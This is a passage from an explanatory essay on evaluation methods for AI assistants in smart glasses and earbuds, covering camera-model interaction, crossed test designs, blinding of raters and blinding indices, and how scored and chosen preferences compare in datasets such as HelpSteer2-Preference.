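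Under the grader's instructions, an answer also fails if it rambles, amounts to "I don't know", or treats the scene as a picture. For example, "There is a cat" passes, but "The image has a cat" fails. Most of the earbuds' answers in the VueBuds comparison mentioned "the image", so they would have failed even when they were right. The rule about "I don't know" matters most for poor pictures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 42.6% on good images to 26.4% on flawed ones, the largest drop of any model. It may have made more mistakes or said more often that it could not see.

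The overall score also depends on the share of flawed pictures in the test set. GPT-4o scored 51.5% overall on WearVQA. *CRAG-MM* (2025), another test set with smart-glasses pictures, had a target of only 15% imperfect pictures. With that share, GPT-4o would have scored about 56.6% on WearVQA.

### Why a tie cannot separate the camera from the model

Suppose device A combines model A with camera A, and device B combines model B with camera B. Start from device B's average score. Replacing its model with model A, while keeping camera B, changes the score by m. Replacing its camera with camera A, while keeping model B, changes the score by c. Replacing both turns it into device A, but the total change may not be m + c, because one model may cope with a poor picture better than the other. The difference is the interaction, x:

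score of A − score of B = m + c + x.

A test of the two devices measures only the left side, no matter how many raters it has. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 5.

| | Camera A (poor) | Camera B (good) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Model B | 2.7 | 3.3 |

As sold, devices A and B both score 3.3, even though model A is better than model B on both cameras. Here m is 4.1 − 3.3 = 0.8, c is 2.7 − 3.3 = −0.6, and x must be −0.2 for the total to be zero. The interaction is negative because model A leads by 0.8 points on the good camera but only 0.6 on the poor one.

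The near-tie between the earbuds and the glasses could mean that one device's better model made up for its worse camera, or that the two models were equally good and so were the two cameras. In the second case, the two untested combinations would also have scored about 3.3.

Finding out requires a crossed design, which tests every model on every camera. With two models and two cameras, this takes four sets of answers instead of two. The interaction is the sum of the two as-sold scores minus the sum of the two swapped scores: (3.3 + 3.3) − (4.1 + 2.7) = −0.2.

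WearVQA includes a small crossed test that varies image size instead of the camera. Chang and colleagues reduced each of 413 high-resolution images to two sizes and gave both versions to four models.

| Model | 960 × 1280 pixels | 1536 × 2048 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 38.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.8% | 32.7% |

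A buyer comparing glasses that use GPT-4o and smaller images with glasses that use Gemini and larger images would find them nearly level, at 43.8% and 42.4%. Starting from the Gemini glasses, changing only the model lowers the score by 0.7 points, and changing only the image size lowers it by 7.5. The interaction between model and image size is 9.6 points, larger than either of these effects. GPT-4o is clearly ahead on small images and level with Gemini on larger ones, so any claim about which model is better has to specify the image size.

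A two-point change here is eight or nine questions and could be chance. Gemini's gain of 7.5 points is about 31 questions, which is less likely to be chance. The results here are mixed, whereas larger images helped every model in the earbud test. Even the smaller WearVQA images have about 16 times as many pixels as the earbuds' captures. Extra resolution probably helps most when the important details are still too small to make out.

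Interactions may also come from a model's training images. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that common training collections consist mostly of well-lit photographs, and a model trained on those may perform poorly on a small grey image. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that encoders, the parts of models that turn pictures into numbers, also capture the type of camera. In the test, an encoder had to match a photograph to a second one of the same object, taken with a different type of camera. When the wrong choices came from the same type of camera as the first photograph, the success rate of an otherwise near-perfect encoder could fall below 85%.

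### Four ways to set up the comparison

Researchers have to decide which picture each model receives and which picture the raters see. Four combinations are useful, and they answer different questions.

| Design | Each model answers from | Raters see | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own capture, shown to raters | its own device's capture | that capture | Did the assistant make good use of the picture it had? |
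| Own capture, reference photograph | its own device's capture | one clear photograph | Which device gives better answers about the real scene? |
| Common input | the same image file | that file | Which model does better on this image? |
| Crossed | every camera's capture in turn | one clear photograph | How much does each part contribute, and does one depend on the other? |

Showing raters each device's capture helps engineers find faults. If the label is legible in the capture and the answer is wrong, the model caused the error. But such a test is hard to keep blind, which is one reason Kim and colleagues used the second design for most of their questions.

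Model rankings usually use the common-input design. In *SUPERGLASSES*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the same 2,422 pictures from three brands of smart glasses. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among these models with 43.0%, just ahead of GPT-4o with 41.9%. The results table lists some models under the names of glasses, with Llama under Ray-Ban Meta and Qwen under RayNeo. The largest Qwen model scored higher than the largest Llama model (37.7% against 31.6%), but this doesn't show that RayNeo glasses are better than Ray-Ban Meta glasses, because both models were given the same pictures. The scores can't be used to compare the cameras either, because each picture came from only one brand.

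A shared picture is not neutral, since someone has to choose how much of the scene it includes. The earbuds' two cameras together cover 108 degrees from side to side, and the Ray-Ban Meta camera covers 100. At the same resolution, a wider view includes more of the room but leaves fewer pixels for an object in the middle, such as a cereal box. A wider view can also change the correct answer to "what do you see?" Researchers can crop every image to the area common to all of them, but this removes the wider camera's advantage, since it may capture something at the edge that the other misses.

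Timing causes a similar problem. The earbuds take about 0.8 seconds to capture and deliver a pair of images, so they may record a passing bus at a different moment from the glasses. Researchers can trigger all the cameras together, or photograph only things that stay still, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos did. Using still objects makes a fair comparison easier but leaves out the motion blur that wearers get. Better pictures can also take longer, as one earbud image takes 0.71 seconds at the larger size and 0.18 seconds at the smaller.

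The hardest part of a crossed test is often getting a picture into a closed product. Qwen2.5-VL accepts any image file, but Kim and colleagues questioned the Ray-Ban Meta glasses by pointing them at a scene and speaking. A tester could point the glasses at a screen showing the earbuds' picture, but the glasses would capture it again with their own camera, so the answer would reflect both cameras.

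Three of the four combinations of camera and model would still be useful. Comparing Qwen2.5-VL's answers to pictures from the earbuds and the glasses would show how much the better camera helps that model. Comparing its answer with that of Meta's model on the same picture from the glasses would show the effect of changing the model. These two comparisons account for the whole gap between the devices. The missing fourth combination, Meta's model with the earbuds' camera, would show whether the camera and the model account for different shares of the gap when the model is changed first.

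Glasses may save one version of a photograph and send their assistant another. WearVQA includes images of about 3024 by 4032 pixels and many more of about 720 by 1280, which Chang and colleagues describe as a typical size for easy transfer to a server. If the assistant works from the smaller version, giving Qwen2.5-VL the full photograph would overstate what the camera contributes.

### How a clear photograph can make raters harsher

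One of the photographs that Garg and colleagues used shows part of a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero. Three of the four models called it Pepsi, and the other called it Dr Pepper. Gemini's caption describes a blue cardboard box with the word "zero" in white. Pepsi is a reasonable guess from those details, but someone looking at a clear photograph of the whole box would see that it is wrong.

Showing raters a sharp reference photograph can also lower the score of an honest answer. Suppose an assistant replies, "It's a can, but I can't read the label." A rater might give that a 4 when shown the blurred capture and a 2 when shown the sharp photograph. If a rival with a better camera reads the label and gets a 4 either way, switching to the reference photograph turns a tie into a two-point gap.

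These scores are invented, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues measured the effect in people. Researchers could easily test it by giving all raters the same answers, showing half of them the capture and half the clear photograph, and comparing the scores.

The harsher score is usually the right one for a user, because a wrong answer can do the same harm whether the cause was a blurred picture or the model. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and one recalled an AI tool that identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person, so a plausible wrong answer would often go unnoticed.

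The more lenient score, which judges an answer by what the camera captured, is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix. If the answer was reasonable given the image, a new model may not help much, and the money is better spent on the camera or on helping the user aim it.

### Tests of complete smart glasses

DXOMARK's *AI-Powered SmartGlasses* comes close to holding the model fixed while the camera changes. DXOMARK, a commercial camera-testing laboratory, had six pairs of glasses read the same printed chart from 40 cm away under three light levels, with the same spoken or written request. It tested each pair with a single AI model throughout. Some pairs with the same model still gave different results, which DXOMARK attributes partly to how each device captures and processes the picture. That is plausible, but two products can also run the same model with different instructions, and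 DXOMARK published no scores for others to check.

In DXOMARK's *Are smartglasses ready to replace smartphones*, Rokid's glasses read printed text best at every light level. DXOMARK thinks this may be because Rokid sharpens its images heavily, which makes letters easier for the model to read but makes ordinary photographs look unnatural. Quark's glasses took the best photographs overall, so anyone choosing by picture quality alone would have picked the wrong pair for reading. *From faces to HDR scenes* (2026) found large differences between the cameras of several smart glasses and an iPhone's, but it measured only the images, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about the assistants' answers.

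Some glasses also allow the opposite test, keeping the camera and changing the model. In a March 2026 release carried by Fortune (2026), Rokid announced that wearers can switch between AI models. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I traveled 5,000 miles with Rokid Glasses* preferred Gemini to ChatGPT for recognising places and images, but this is one person's impression, formed while knowing which model was answering. A tester could do better by fixing the glasses to a stand, asking each model the same questions several times and hiding the models' names from raters.

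DXOMARK says several of its six pairs of glasses support more than one assistant. If two pairs support the same two assistants, a tester could compare every combination of glasses and assistant without having to get an image file into either product. The images would still vary a little between questions, so each combination would need several tries.

An end-to-end comparison is enough for most buyers if it resembles the way they will use the device. A test with small print and low light would suit someone who wants menus read aloud in dim restaurants. A blind buyer would learn more from a test in which blind people took the pictures, since GPT-4.1 scored 98.5% on clean photographs but only 74.9% on flawed ones. The result also applies only to the versions tested, and a company can replace the model in a pair of glasses overnight without changing the camera.

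## Egocentric Co-Pilot: rating smart glasses from anonymised recordings

Testers often can't feed a picture of their choosing into a closed product, but they can record what the product does and ask people to judge the recording. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for smart glasses in *Egocentric Co-Pilot*. In their assistant for RayNeo X2 glasses, a language model interprets each request and calls other programs, such as a weather service or a chess engine. The team compared it with commercial devices and with a human assistant who handled the same requests.

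Four people rated the recordings. Egocentric Co-Pilot averaged 4.70 out of 5, higher than every commercial device, and the human averaged 4.92. The paper's figure shows 4.68 and 4.90 instead, with no explanation for the difference, but the gap between the system and the human is 0.22 in both cases.

Blinding matters a great deal with only four raters. If one of them recognised Egocentric Co-Pilot and gave it an extra point every time, its average would rise by 0.25, more than the gap between its average and the human's.

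### What the raters received

The team gave every system the same prompts in the same surroundings and recorded each session in a log, which contained a transcript, key video frames and a short summary of what the system did. They then removed the systems' names and shuffled the logs. Raters gave each log two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the assistant understood the request and one for how successfully it carried it out. The published score is the average of the two.

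That average can hide a large difference between the two scores. One device replied that it did not support restaurant reservations yet. A rater might reasonably give it a 5 for understanding the request perfectly and a 1 for doing nothing about it. Its average would be 3, the same as that of an assistant that scored 3 on both.

The paper's main text describes the logs as clips with audio and video, while the appendix lists only transcripts, frames and summaries. If raters heard the audio, they could have recognised a product by its synthetic voice, and the human assistant would have been obvious.

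The number of systems is also unclear. The appendix gives it as nine, including Egocentric Co-Pilot and the human, but the paper's table of example answers has eleven rows. Nine of those rows are commercial products, so the appendix figure may cover only these. The products include the Rabbit r1, which is a handheld device, and the Apple Vision Pro, which is a headset.

The caption says participants saw these examples, but they can't have seen the table as printed, because it names every system. The table also has ticks and crosses, mostly beside place names in the answers, to show which devices had located the user correctly. The paper does not say whether raters saw these marks, and the team may have added them for readers along with the system names. Even without the marks, raters who saw this version of the weather answers could have worked out which locations were right, because the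 team replaced correct place names with a placeholder and left the wrong ones in.

Yang and colleagues print two requests, for the weather and for a restaurant booking, and both can be answered without a picture. They also mention simple planning, which often doesn't need a picture, and board game advice, which requires a view of the board. The overall scores therefore measure how useful an assistant was across a mix of tasks, and a device with a poor camera could do well on many of them.

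### What a recording holds fixed

Yang and colleagues chose recordings because live sessions would mix the quality of the AI with differences in hardware and network connectivity. Recordings shield raters from some of these differences. Raters didn't have to wear a heavy frame or read a dim display, and all four could judge the same answer, whereas in live sessions each would have received a different one, perhaps over a weaker connection. A transcript also doesn't show how long the answer took.

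Anonymised recordings still preserve any effect the hardware and network had on the answer. If a microphone garbled the question or a camera blurred a label, the resulting mistake is in the log. When the RayNeo X3 Pro replied that it could not find any weather information "at the moment", a rater could not tell whether the connection had failed or the assistant was at fault. The study therefore compares the devices end to end, and any bad luck during the recording counts against a device with all four raters.

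Recordings also leave out problems that would matter to a buyer. The team's own glasses can stream continuously for about 20 minutes on battery power, slow down as the battery drains, and need a stable connection. A transcript of a short, successful session would show little of this.

The most informative comparison may be between Egocentric Co-Pilot and the assistant that comes with RayNeo's X2, since both run on much the same hardware. If that assistant was among those rated, Egocentric Co-Pilot must have beaten it, and a better camera or microphone is unlikely to be the reason.

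The printed weather answers raise doubt about whether the surroundings were identical. Among the devices marked as having the right location, the Apple Vision Pro reported cloud and about 20°C, Ray-Ban Meta reported sun and 23°C, and the Even G1 reported clear skies and 28°C. Either the team recorded them at different times or some of the reports were wrong, and a rater with only the transcripts could not tell which.

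### Recognising an assistant without its name

The example answers contain many clues to their sources.

| System | Clues in the printed answers |
|---|---|
| RayNeo X3 Pro and V3 | Both apologise about the weather with "Oh dear" and offer to change the subject |
| RayNeo X2 | Advertises a food-delivery service and a booking app; gives a 98-word weather report for the wrong city |
| SHARGE A1 | Also places the user in Beijing |
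| Rabbit r1 | Describes accepting cookies and completing a CAPTCHA while searching |
| Even G1 | Gives the temperature to a hundredth of a degree |
| Egocentric Co-Pilot | Opens with "Sure thing!" or "Of course!" and asks where the user is |

Some of these clues are also faults that deserve a low score, such as answering a booking request with an advertisement or giving the weather for the wrong city. But as with the repeated "The image shows" in the VueBuds answers, a rater who remembers the advertisement may recognise the same assistant on the next question and mark down a good answer.

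In both examples, Egocentric Co-Pilot and the human asked for the user's location, while several devices gave the weather without asking. The printed exchanges end there, so a rater would have had to decide whether asking a sensible question counts as carrying out the task. The paper does not give the scores for these examples.

The summaries could also introduce bias. The paper does not say who wrote them, but it was presumably someone on the team who knew which system was the team's own. That person could summarise the same exchange as "asked for the location before checking the forecast" or "failed to provide the weather". Both are accurate, but a rater would probably score the first higher. The choice of key frames could also favour one system, even if the person choosing them tried to be fair. The team could have reduced the risk by giving the work to someone who did not know the systems'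 names, or by omitting the summaries and letting raters read the transcripts.

### How well people and programs identify models

*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on answers about pictures. Fifteen people studied 50 examples of how three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) had described the same image. They then named the model behind each of 90 new captions and were right 78.37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini tended to mention the camera angle and Claude the lighting, while GPT-4o favoured the phrase "image depicts".

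Ten of the fifteen had a background in mathematics or AI research, and all had labelled examples to learn from. Raters in a normal comparison have no such training and would probably do worse at naming the model, though they may still notice that two answers came from the same model.

Programs are even better at identifying models from their answers. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that picked the right one of five chat models for 97.1% of text answers, compared with 20% by chance. It was around 50% accurate when it saw only the first token (a word or part of a word). Habitual openings such as "Oh dear" therefore seriously weaken blinding.

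Current AI models can identify which company's model wrote a text without special training or a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 one story, news article or opinion piece at a time. It named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other companies. It almost never named the exact version of a recent model. These texts are much longer than a typical spoken reply, so the figures may not carry over to smart glasses, but they suggest that removing names is weak blinding when the judge is an AI model.

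Other studies found that people were much worse at recognising AI writing. In *Confidence without consensus*, eight urologists read 60 research abstracts, each written by a person or by one of three AI models. They correctly identified the AI abstracts 49.3% of the time and the human ones 62.4%. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants correctly attributed 56.1% of therapists' responses and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. Blinding can evidently work when the texts serve the same purpose and have a similar form. But telling a person from a machine is a different task from noticing that one assistant always apologises in the same words.

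Recognition matters only if it changes the ratings. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested this with pairs of literary passages, one by GPT-4 and one by a human author. Some readers saw the true labels and others saw them swapped. Readers chose the AI passage more often when it was labelled as human-written. The effect (Cohen's h) was 0.277 for these readers, or about 14 percentage points if choices are close to even, and 0.703 for AI judges. A preference for human authors is little evidence of how people feel about different brands of glasses, but the same method could measure that too.

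### Testing whether the blinding held

The simplest test of blinding is to ask raters which system they think produced each answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated answers to patients' questions, half written by clinicians and half by an AI system. With each rating, they guessed the source as "human clinician", "LLM" or "not sure". They identified the source correctly in 697 of 864 cases (80.7%), and in 87.5% of the cases where they made a definite guess, so the blinding had largely failed.

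The AI answers scored 4.37 on average and the clinicians' answers 3.58. That gap may entirely reflect a difference in quality, but the ratings can't be treated as blind. The clinicians' accuracy at guessing an answer's source also varied, so a study should report each rater's guesses, especially if it has only four raters.

Clinical trials summarise such guesses with a blinding index. The Bang index, calculated separately for each group, is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. It is 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong and 0 if the two balance. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example. Cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart scans on which either an AI model or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had made the first measurement. After each scan, they guessed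 which of the two had made it.

| First measurement by | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | (557 − 427)/1,740 = 0.075 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | (573 − 418)/1,755 = 0.088 |

He and colleagues report these two values for the opposite groups, but the counts support the order shown here. Both values are well within −0.2 to 0.2, the range researchers usually regard as good blinding. For comparison, the guesses in the diabetes study give an average Bang index of about 0.69.

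Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare this index with two others and warn against relying too heavily on such cut-offs. The older James index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more people answer "don't know". Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, show how this can mislead. If 170 of 200 people say they don't know and the other 30 all guess right, the James index is 0.85, which looks like good blinding.

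The number of "don't know" answers also depends on how someone asks the question. At two sites of the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients gave that answer. Petroff and colleagues therefore recommend making everyone choose. Their index compares how often the two groups make the same guess. In the heart-scan trial, leaving out the unsure answers, cardiologists guessed "AI" for 56.6% of the AI measurements and 42.2% of the sonographers', a difference of 0.14, where 0 would mean perfect blinding.

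This comparison matters for well-known products. If every rater guesses "Ray-Ban Meta" for every answer because it is the only brand they know, they will be right about all of Meta's answers and its Bang index will be 1, even though they haven't recognised any of them. The simple index will be 0 because they guess the same way about the other device.

The James index can handle more than two systems, but the other two indices are designed for comparing two. If raters had to choose among eleven names, they would guess correctly about 9% of the time, but many would not know the products. Researchers could instead show a rater answers to two different questions and ask whether the same system gave both. If half the pairs come from the same system, a rater who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. This test detects recognition even when no rater can name the device.

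The last step is to compare ratings by what the raters guessed about the source. He and colleagues measured how much cardiologists changed initial estimates of the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. When the cardiologists were unsure of the source, they changed AI measurements by 1.85 points on average and sonographers' by 3.56. When they thought the source was AI, they changed AI measurements by 3.64 points and sonographers' by 3.82, too close to show a clear difference. They changed the AI measurements less in every group, but most of the AI's advantage came from cases where they had no firm opinion about the source.

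Such results are hard to interpret because quality can influence the guess. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical experts gave higher marks to the student texts that they correctly identified as students' work. Believing that a student wrote a text may have raised its marks, or features that the experts admired may have helped them recognise the author. Many who guessed wrong said they had underestimated the students or overestimated ChatGPT, which suggests they guessed partly from quality.

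Petroff and colleagues advise asking patients for their guess before a treatment has had time to work. Raters of written answers have no such period, because they see the quality as soon as they read. Asking them to guess before they score would also encourage them to look for clues. It is better to collect the guess after the scores are final, or to ask a separate group to guess. Researchers can then hold quality fixed by comparing scores for the same answer from raters who recognised it and raters who did not. Assigning true and false labels at random, as in *The human-authorship halo*, gives firmer evidence that belief itself changes the score.

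### Rewriting answers into one style

If style identifies an assistant, researchers could have another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style, but style is part of what the user gets. Someone listening through glasses may prefer a ten-word reply to a 98-word one, and rewriting both to the same length would remove a real advantage. In the diabetes study, the AI's largest lead was in empathy, at 1.06 points, and a neutral rewrite would probably erase much of it. Rewriting can also correct a clumsy sentence or introduce a mistake.

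Rewriting captions does not hide their source from a program either. When Tao and colleagues paraphrased the captions, a classifier still identified which of three models had written them between 95% and 98% of the time. Even when they reduced each caption to keywords, it was right 92.86% of the time. The models differ in what they mention, and a faithful paraphrase has to preserve that difference. People might find paraphrased captions much harder to recognise than the originals, but Tao and colleagues did not test this.

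Asking the assistants for a common format is gentler, but it also does little to hide which assistant wrote an answer. Sun and colleagues told four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

Changing the output to keep raters blind can also remove something useful. The AI in the heart-scan trial could mark every heartbeat in a video, which a busy sonographer rarely has time to do, but He and colleagues showed cardiologists only one marked heartbeat so that the AI's work would resemble a sonographer's. This was reasonable for a trial of a single measurement.

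The objection is convincing when researchers want to know which assistant people would rather use. Raters should then see the original answers, including the apologies and advertisements, and researchers should remove only what a user would never encounter, such as a transcriber's spelling mistakes. A plain rewrite makes more sense for comparing the quality of the assistants' information, if someone checks it against the original. With enough money for both, researchers could show the originals to one group and the rewrites to another, and see how much of an assistant's lead disappears. Adjusting for style statistically after the ratings are in is cheaper and leaves the answers intact.

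## HelpSteer2-Preference: the same answers scored and compared

Raters in the VueBuds and Egocentric Co-Pilot studies scored the answers but were not asked to choose between them, so neither study can show whether choosing would have produced the same winner. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators do both. Their dataset contains only text, so cameras can't affect the comparison between scoring and choosing.

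The researchers, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, wanted training data for reward models, AI models that predict how much people will like an answer. Some developers train reward models on scores and others on choices between answers. Comparing the two methods fairly requires both kinds of judgement about the same answers.

### Scoring both answers, then choosing

Each annotator saw a prompt and two answers, and scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then rated one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and wrote a short justification. The researchers coded these choices from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators could instead choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless,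 as in one example where both gave the wrong time in Singapore.

This scale is almost the same as ITU's comparison scale for television pictures, but ITU's has a zero in the middle and this one has no "equally good" option. Wang and colleagues wanted to make annotators choose and look harder at small differences. As a result, an annotator who sees no difference must still report one. Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter of two answers that are otherwise tied, so an answer can be rated "slightly better" just because it is shorter.

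Under that rule, every tie in the earbud study would have gone to the glasses, which gave the shorter answer in all 17 pairs. Kim and colleagues told their raters to ignore length, so raters with identical opinions could have picked different winners under the two sets of instructions.

The guidelines also rank the criteria, with following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators should rate a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one. Such rules help annotators agree, but their preferences then partly reflect the rules and may differ from what the same people would like as users.

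Other developers allow ties. *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes annotators who also score each answer from 1 to 5 before choosing, but on a five-step scale with "Tie" in the middle. Taking the strength of each preference into account did not change the ranking of models, though the developers found that the extra steps on the scale made annotators more confident.

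### How closely the scores matched the choices

Scale AI, the company that managed the annotators, gave each task to three to five people, who worked independently. The researchers combined the annotators' choices into one preference per task and compared it with the gap between the two answers' helpfulness scores. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% had a score gap of three or four points.

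This is far closer than the 40.6% agreement that Bansal and colleagues found between scores and choices, but their scores and choices came from different workers. Here the same person gave both, one after the other, with both answers in view. Someone who has just scored one answer 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to choose the 2. Combining several people's judgements also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The correlation shows that scores and choices can agree closely when one person gives both, but it is weak evidence of whether separate groups of scorers and choosers would agree.

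When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues plausibly conclude that annotators can distinguish answers more finely by choosing between them than by scoring them on a five-point scale.

Chance could also produce many of these preferences, because the researchers kept only the three most similar choices for each task. The preferences could appear even if the annotators saw no difference and tossed a coin to decide which answer to call slightly better.

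| Annotators on the task | Chance that at least three make the same choice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

With five annotators and two options, at least three must agree. The real annotators wrote down their reasons, so coin-tossing is an extreme case, but 45.5% is not high enough to rule out a lot of guessing. A better test would be to show the equal-score pairs to a second group and see whether they prefer the same answers.

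The reward models provide some independent evidence that scores and choices carry similar information. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, the best model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% and the best trained only on choices reached 92.7%. A model trained on which answer raters chose, but not on how strongly they preferred it, reached 91.5%. Training on scores and then choices gave 93.7%. These differences are small, but they suggest that it is worth asking raters how much better the preferred answer is.

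### Why agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement between annotators) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance).

Squaring makes a disagreement between −3 and 3 count much more than one between −1 and 1. The researchers calculated kappa at three stages.

| Choices included | Weighted kappa |
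|---|---|
| All of them | 0.489 |
| The three most similar per task, without tasks where these still differed by more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without tasks whose overall preference was zero | 0.878 |

For example, if four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar choices are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the researchers dropped the task. They removed 10% of tasks this way. They also dropped another 22% that had an overall preference of zero, usually because annotators leaned slightly in different directions. This left 7,118 pairs.

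Agreement rises because each step discards disagreement before the next measurement. For example, if five annotators chose by coin toss, their kappa would be about 0 before filtering. After filtering, the three remaining choices on each task would always be identical, so kappa would be 1 even though the choices were random. Dropping the zeros also raises kappa because the remaining preferences lie further apart. This increases the disagreement expected by chance, so the same actual disagreement lowers kappa by less.

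Filtering makes sense for training, since a reward model learns little from a pair of answers that splits people evenly. But the filtered data give a misleading picture of users, because a company's customers include people who dislike its assistant's answers.

The filtered figures also exaggerate the advantage of choosing over scoring. Wang and colleagues compare agreement of 0.878 for filtered choices with 0.791 for helpfulness scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the scores, reports helpfulness agreement of 0.465 before quality checks, close to the 0.489 for unfiltered choices.

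Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 scores, including those left out of the public release. They converted each annotator's two scores into a preference and found that annotators clearly diverged on 24% of pairs. Kappa was 0.389 for these derived preferences and 0.489 for the unfiltered direct choices, which suggests that people are more consistent when they choose between answers than when their preferences are calculated by subtracting scores. The difference is only weak evidence, however, because the two kappas use different numbers of categories.

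The researchers also looked for causes in a sample of the HelpSteer2 disagreements, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences in length contributed to 44% of them, formatting to 32% and errors to 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste, which another round of quality checks would not resolve. In a second dataset, for example, two answers to whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and some people prefer the longer kind while others prefer the shorter.

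Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, extended the forced choice to 40,476 pairs, including code and 13 languages other than English. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. The researchers also dropped a pair if any annotator marked both answers invalid, though such failures matter to anyone choosing an assistant. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) notes that the data were filtered before public release, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the original set of judgements.

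### Newer comparisons of scoring and choosing

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* makes the most closely matched comparison. Five experts for each of three kinds of Chinese painting judged the same 50 works, both by choosing between them and by scoring them. Their agreement on the ranking, measured by Kendall's W (which is 1 when everyone ranks the works identically), was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. The experts made 45,900 choices and gave only 3,750 scores, but the researchers report that agreement was still higher for choices when they used equal numbers of each. Choices alone did not determine where the paintings belonged on a five-point scale. Two ways of converting choices into scores differed by 0.28 points on average, and by 0.16 when the researchers tied the scale to paintings whose scores the experts had largely agreed on.

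*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters could recover a known order of quality. An AI model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored answers against a detailed checklist or chose the better answer in each pair. Individual choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 54.2% and 4.7 minutes for checklist scoring.

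The better answers also tended to be longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 pairs again after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would be right about 56% of the time, barely ahead of the checklist. A longer answer may be more thorough in legal work, but when glasses speak the answer aloud, raters who favor length could pick the assistant that is worse to use.

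Asking people to choose between two answers does not always improve agreement much. In Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, the same professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and chose the better of two. Agreement was low with all three methods.

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
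|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Seeing both translations helped most when the translators also had to point out the errors. Song and colleagues suggest that when people only choose between translations, they have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads. This matters for the earbud study, where raters had to combine accuracy, clarity and helpfulness into one number.

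Only one of these studies used photographs, and it was small. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to score ten captions from 1 to 5 and to choose the better of two captions for each of ten pictures. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.69 for preferences derived from the scores and 0.78 for choices. The captions differed between the tasks, so some of that gap may come from easier pairs. Agreement rose to 0.85 in a third task, where people chose which of two pictures had the better-fitting caption and the pairs differed more in quality. Choosing took almost as long as scoring (9.5 seconds against 10.2) because people had twice as much to read.

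The rating format can change how far one system leads another, and perhaps which one wins. Bansal and colleagues also compared two improved versions of Alpaca-7B, one that selected its answers with a reward model trained on scores and one that used a reward model trained on choices. When people judged by choosing, the choice-trained version improved on the original's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained version by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the choice-trained version gained 4.3 points and the score-trained version 5.0. That 0.7-point difference is too small to prove a reversal, but the choice-trained version's large lead clearly disappeared.

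### From telephone lines to "Good"

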